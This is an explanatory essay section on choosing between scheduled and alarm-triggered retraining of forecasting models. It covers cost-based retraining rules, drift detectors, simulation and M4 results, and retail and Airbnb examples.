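A score alarm doesn't show whether a new model would do better, or whether the improvement would be worth its cost. In the earlier example of growing scatter, the average log loss rose by 0.625 nats, but a refit could recover only 0.22. If each 0.1 nats costs the operator $200 a day in reserves and a refit costs $3,000, the refit would save $440 a day and pay for itself in a week. It would be worthwhile if the volatility lasted all winter, but not if it ended after five days.

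The operator can see scores rise on a chart and estimate the possible improvement with a shadow model, but neither the chart nor the model shows what retraining would cost or how long the new conditions will last.

### Four possible responses

If a shadow model scores no better than the deployed one, the team should do nothing, unless both models use the same broken input. In that case, the team should repair the input.

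Recalibration corrects the stated probabilities but can't restore lost information. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the team has to check the corrected model on new data, because the data used to make the correction no longer show the faults it removed.

Recalibration needs much less new data than a refit because estimating k coefficients from n observations adds about k/(2n) nats of loss. If a shifted mean adds 0.125 nats of loss, a two-parameter correction starts to reduce the loss after roughly 8 independent observations of the new conditions, while a refit of 50 coefficients on new data alone needs about 200.

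Recalibration takes less work than retraining, but it can make forecasts worse. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained three click models on five days of advertising data and recalibrated them for each of the next four days. Liu measured the average gap between forecast and observed click rates across 15 groups of forecasts. Corrections fitted on the preceding six hours cut this gap by up to 61%, but widened it in about a third of cases. In the worst case, a model had forecast too few clicks in the evening, so the correction raised its forecasts for the next day, when they were already too high.

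On the same test days, a correction based on twelve hours of data did harm in 3 to 5 of 36 cases, compared with 13 to 17 for six hours and 9 to 11 for 24. The range of hours mattered more than the number of ads, since a 5% sample spread over the twelve hours gave 88% of the improvement. Each correction took one to two seconds, compared with more than 20 minutes to train and evaluate the three models. Liu also tried recalibrating only when the recent gap was large, which didn't help. The gap is not a proper score, and in 9 of 48 cases it moved in the opposite direction from log loss, so a team should judge a correction by its log loss on the following day.

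Refitting re-estimates the same kind of model on newer data. Changing the model's form means choosing different predictors or a different structure, which takes more work and checking.

### Katz's retraining rule

Katz compares the cost of retraining with the loss expected from waiting one more period. The loss is the predictive regret, which in terms of log loss is

r = max(0, deployed model's log loss − shadow model's log loss).

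The rule is to retrain when the expected regret for the next period exceeds λ, the cost of retraining expressed in the same units.

The operator can estimate the regret from past scores or from what Katz calls learning debt, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the shadow and the deployed model have learned about their parameters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their forecasts is the deployed model's expected extra log loss if the shadow's forecast is right. For example, if the shadow's mean forecast of demand is 500 MW lower than the deployed model's, and both forecasts have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the expected extra loss is 0.125 nats an hour. The operator can calculate this before the outcome is known, but has to trust the shadow's forecast.

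The costs can be rough estimates. In an example from an earlier essay by Katz, retraining costs about $1,000 and stale forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is stale, that threshold rises to four days. Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes.

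With the same numbers, an operator who reviews the model every day would never retrain under the one-period rule, because the daily regret is $500 and retraining costs $1,000. Yet a month of waiting costs $15,000. Katz acknowledges that a full treatment would include future periods and could move the threshold. In practice, it is better to compare the cost of retraining with the total regret expected until the model would otherwise be replaced.

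### The simulation and the Airbnb case

Katz tested several policies on simulated streams of 200 periods, in which an outcome depended on one predictor. The predictor's coefficient jumped or drifted, or the noise variance rose three- to sixfold. Combining these three changes with four probabilities of change and six retraining costs gave 72 scenarios. Each policy's total cost was its retraining costs plus its predictive regret.

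The best new policy retrained when the learning debt passed a tuned threshold. It had a lower total cost than a tuned calendar in all 72 scenarios and than a tuned CUSUM on score gaps in 58. On average, its total cost was 0.677 times the calendar's and 0.975 times the CUSUM's. The ordinary CUSUM therefore achieved most of the same gain over the calendar.

The policy closest to the written rule did worse. It estimated the next period's regret from the debt and compared that estimate with the cost of retraining. It beat the calendar in 67 scenarios but the CUSUM in only 6. This may be because it looked only one period ahead, whereas the other policies were tuned on whole runs and could take later savings into account.

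The threshold applies only to debt above what is normal for a model of that age, so that the shadow's ordinary learning doesn't trigger a refit. Katz takes the square root of the debt, subtracts the normal value for that age, and divides by the standard deviation in stable simulations. In streams without any change, the adjusted policy retrained 1.39 times on average, against 8.06 for the CUSUM and 46.83 for the calendar. The CUSUM still had a slightly lower total cost, 0.550 against 0.565. The calendar's total cost was 2.773, against 0.880 for never retraining, so it retrained far too often for a stable stream and was a weak baseline there.

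The results also depend on the cost of retraining. The six costs ranged from 0.1 to 4 times a base unit, which Katz took from the distribution of one-period regrets in calibration data.

| Base unit | Size (nats) | Wins against calendar | Relative cost | Wins against CUSUM | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median regret | 0.0125 | 48 of 72 | 0.895 | 26 of 72 | 1.049 |
| 75th percentile (main result) | 0.0807 | 72 of 72 | 0.677 | 58 of 72 | 0.975 |
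| Mean regret | 0.1490 | 72 of 72 | 0.639 | 63 of 72 | 0.965 |

When retraining takes very few resources, the best fixed schedule retrains almost constantly, so a trigger can improve on it only slightly. The simulation also favours learning debt because its model is simple enough to calculate the debt exactly. For a large neural network, the operator would have to rely on score differences or an approximation.

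Katz adds a case from Airbnb that other researchers can't reproduce, since the data are confidential. Over 104 weeks in 2023 and 2024, the model forecast how far ahead guests book, and Airbnb retrained it twice a year. On 26 January 2024 a change in payment policy moved bookings closer to the date of stay. Under the debt policy, Airbnb would have retrained the model on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next scheduled retraining on 28 June. It would also have retrained the model in June 2023, when there was no visible event.

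In this case, each stale week counted as a third of a unit and each unnecessary retraining as two thirds. The calendar's total penalty was 22 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 9.33 units, and the debt policy's was 6 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3.33. These weights are assumed, and the comparison doesn't measure forecast accuracy. A quarterly calendar that included 28 June would have retrained the model nine weeks after the change, with a total penalty of about 7.67 units. The case mainly shows how long a model can stay stale after a sudden change when scheduled retraining is infrequent. A team that knew about the new payment policy could have planned a refit without any monitor. Katz's essay suggests requiring less evidence for retraining around launches, price changes and other known events.

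### When to change the model's form

*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice of model form. Specification debt is −ln π, where π is the deployed form's current probability, given the data, among a fixed set of candidates. If changing the form costs $200 and a wrong form would cost $50 a month for a year, the change can be worthwhile only if the probability that the form is wrong exceeds 200/600, which means a debt above −ln(2/3) = 0.41. Even then, the change may not be worthwhile, because a more probable form may give nearly the same forecasts. A fixed schedule is the special case in which evidence against every form builds up at the same constant rate.

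The study used 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, with up to 12 usable forms of exponential smoothing, a family of methods that weight recent observations more heavily. Every policy re-estimated the parameters each month, and they differed only in how often they searched for a new form. The study measured the absolute error of forecasts up to three months ahead, scaled by the typical change from one year to the next.

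| Policy | Error relative to monthly search | Computing time relative to monthly search | Searches in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search every month | 1.0000 | 1.00 | 36 |
| Search every 4 months | 1.0000 | 0.28 | 9 |
| Search every 8 months | 1.0006 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Trigger on recent errors | 0.9998 | 0.27 | 9.0 |
| Trigger on score gap | 1.0022 | 0.28 | 5.1 |
| Search once | 1.0087 | 0.06 | 1 |

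A search every eight months matched a monthly search almost exactly and used a sixth of the computing time. Even never searching again raised the error by less than 1%, so no trigger could have reduced the error much.

The trigger on recent errors divides a smoothed average of the signed errors by a smoothed average of their absolute sizes. It had no advantage at any horizon up to 18 months over a four-month schedule with the same number of searches. It looks slightly better than the eight-month schedule, but it led to searches nearly twice as often. The ratio starts at 1 after each reset, so three errors in the same direction are enough to set off the trigger, whatever the quality of the model.

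The score-gap trigger fitted all the candidate forms every six months and compared them on the latest twelve months. Its results depended on how the policy chose a new form after an alarm. When the policy switched to the form that had done best over those twelve months, its three-month forecasts were slightly worse than the eight-month schedule's, but its 18-month forecasts were 0.4% better. When it chose the form using a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, it beat the schedule at all five horizons tested, though by only 0.0010 to 0.0017, on an error of about 0.64 at three months. At 18 months, this version needed 1.24 more seconds of computing per series than the schedule, or about 13 hours over the 38,134 series with enough history.

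In an experiment that froze the model form, an approximation to specification debt had a correlation of only 0.03 with later losses, compared with 0.34 for the score gap. This result favours monitoring scores on new data over measuring fit to old data.

However, the study scores only point forecasts. A new form that corrected the spread but left the mean unchanged would not have improved the score, so the results can't show how often probabilistic forecasts need a new form. Retail data suggest that probabilistic forecasts need refitting somewhat more often than point forecasts. For models trained on many products at once, *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that the best interval between refits on one dataset was 3 to 4 weeks for point forecasts and about 2 weeks for probabilistic forecasts. On another dataset, the best intervals were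 8 to 10 weeks and about 4 weeks. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found the same tendency, and that refitting less often did not make successive forecasts less stable.

### Why schedules are hard to beat

When a model ages steadily, even a roughly chosen schedule is close to the best, and a trigger can't improve on it much. Suppose a refit costs $1,000, and staleness costs nothing on the day of the refit and $5 more each day after that. Refitting every n days then costs an average of 1,000/n + 2.5(n − 1) dollars a day. The best interval is 20 days, at $97.50 a day. Refitting every 14 days costs about 7% more, and every 30 days about 9% more.

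When changes are sudden, a trigger can cost less than a schedule if outcomes arrive quickly. Suppose that once a year, at an unpredictable time, a change makes the forecasts cost an extra $500 a day until the next refit. The best schedule refits about every 38 days and costs about $19,100 a year. A trigger that takes 10 days to respond and gives one false alarm a year costs $7,000 a year. But if the outcomes arrive 35 days late, the trigger takes 45 days to respond and costs $24,500, more than the schedule.

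*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled and triggered retraining in 3,933 runs with a simple classifier, a limited number of refits and a delay before each new model went live. When the model was frozen between refits, the schedule did best after both sudden and gradual changes in the simulated data. Its accuracy after sudden changes was 70.3%, against 61.8% for a trigger on the error rate and 61.4% for ADWIN. After gradual changes, the figures were 71.2%, 61.4% and 55.2%. The triggers had a small lead when conditions alternated between two states, but it could have been due to chance.

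The error-rate trigger typically used 66% to 77% of its refits on noise before the change. ADWIN refitted too rarely, using only 30% of its refits under gradual change. These results partly reflect the fixed budget, since a false alarm early in a run can leave no refits for the real change. The runs also measured accuracy, which misses changes in probabilities that don't alter the predicted class. When the model updated itself after every observation, no policy was meaningfully better than never refitting. Dasari also found that a schedule can fail unnoticed if deployment is slow. Refits were planned every 500 steps, but each took 520 steps to train and deploy, so every other refit was skipped.

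*Prepared for the Unknown* compares a monthly schedule with a drift detector on the 16 series of processor and memory use at the bank ING. The detector monitored the series themselves rather than the forecast scores. According to the paper, it saved 50% to 67% of the refits. Errors were lower for seven series, unchanged for one and higher for eight, mostly by a few percent. For one machine's memory use, the error was 19.2% higher. Its load changed often and briefly, and the detector stopped checking for drift after each alarm while it collected new reference data. The first refit there also came too early to learn the new pattern. The test lasted about seven months and did not include a schedule of one refit every two months, which would have saved about as many refits.

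### Triggers that learn from errors

Kwak, Jung and Park (2027) make the strongest recent case for triggers in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*. They trained a small network to predict from recent forecast errors whether the average error was about to rise. In tests on eight datasets, it had the best average rank among seven policies with each of three forecasting models. With one of those models, TimesNet, its advantage over a tuned schedule was not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

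The learned trigger often beat the tuned schedule by only a small margin. With the simplest model, its squared error was at most about 1% lower on any dataset, and it was slightly higher on two. Kwak and colleagues also compared the trigger with the same number of evenly spaced refits, and the trigger did better on seven of eight datasets. That comparison is hard to interpret because, on one dataset, about 17 evenly spaced refits gave an error of 0.562, while the tuned schedule had an error of 0.451 with 16. Such a large gap probably reflects something other than the number of refits.

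About 71% of the learned trigger's alarms came when the error of a never-refitted model was about to rise, compared with 48% of the scheduled refits. But the error may rise only because the period is harder to forecast, so this doesn't show that a refit would help. The scores were again for point forecasts.

A retraining trigger should also account for the cost of a refit. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, added the cost of refits to the cost of classification errors. On data about electricity prices, ADWIN refitted once on average whether the refit cost was low or high. The best policy in hindsight would have refitted 5.6 times when the cost was low and never when it was high. The paper's method, which forecasts the future error rates of the old and new models and weighs the difference against the refit cost, refitted 2.5 times when the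 cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. It had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

### Choosing between a schedule and a trigger

Retraining on a schedule is the better default when refits are cheap and safe, when the model degrades steadily, or when outcomes are late or scarce. It also suits a team that has to book people for validation in advance. The interval should be longer than the time needed to train and deploy a model, and the team can choose it by replaying past data with several intervals and comparing total costs. Systems that already update with every batch of data, as some advertising systems do, have no separate retraining decision. Katz notes that the decision for them is instead how much to learn from each observation.

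A score trigger is worth its added complexity when each refit is burdensome, for example because a regulator or risk committee has to approve it, and when harmful changes are rare, large and lasting. It also requires a known false alarm rate and outcomes that arrive promptly and in sufficient number to separate a fault from noise. Triggers work poorly for short disturbances, because the refit may arrive after conditions have returned to normal. In Katz's simulations of model-form changes, frequent re-selection did best after lasting shifts, while policies that rarely acted did best when the data contained outliers or brief bursts.

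A team can combine scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining by setting a maximum age for the model and letting an alarm bring the refit forward. After an alarm, the team can fit a candidate, score it alongside the deployed model on the next cases, and switch only if the paired difference in scores is large enough to justify switching. This delays the switch, so the team should shorten the test when a day of bad forecasts does more harm than an unnecessary refit. To find out whether the alarm helps, the team should compare the combined policy with a schedule that makes the same number of refits.
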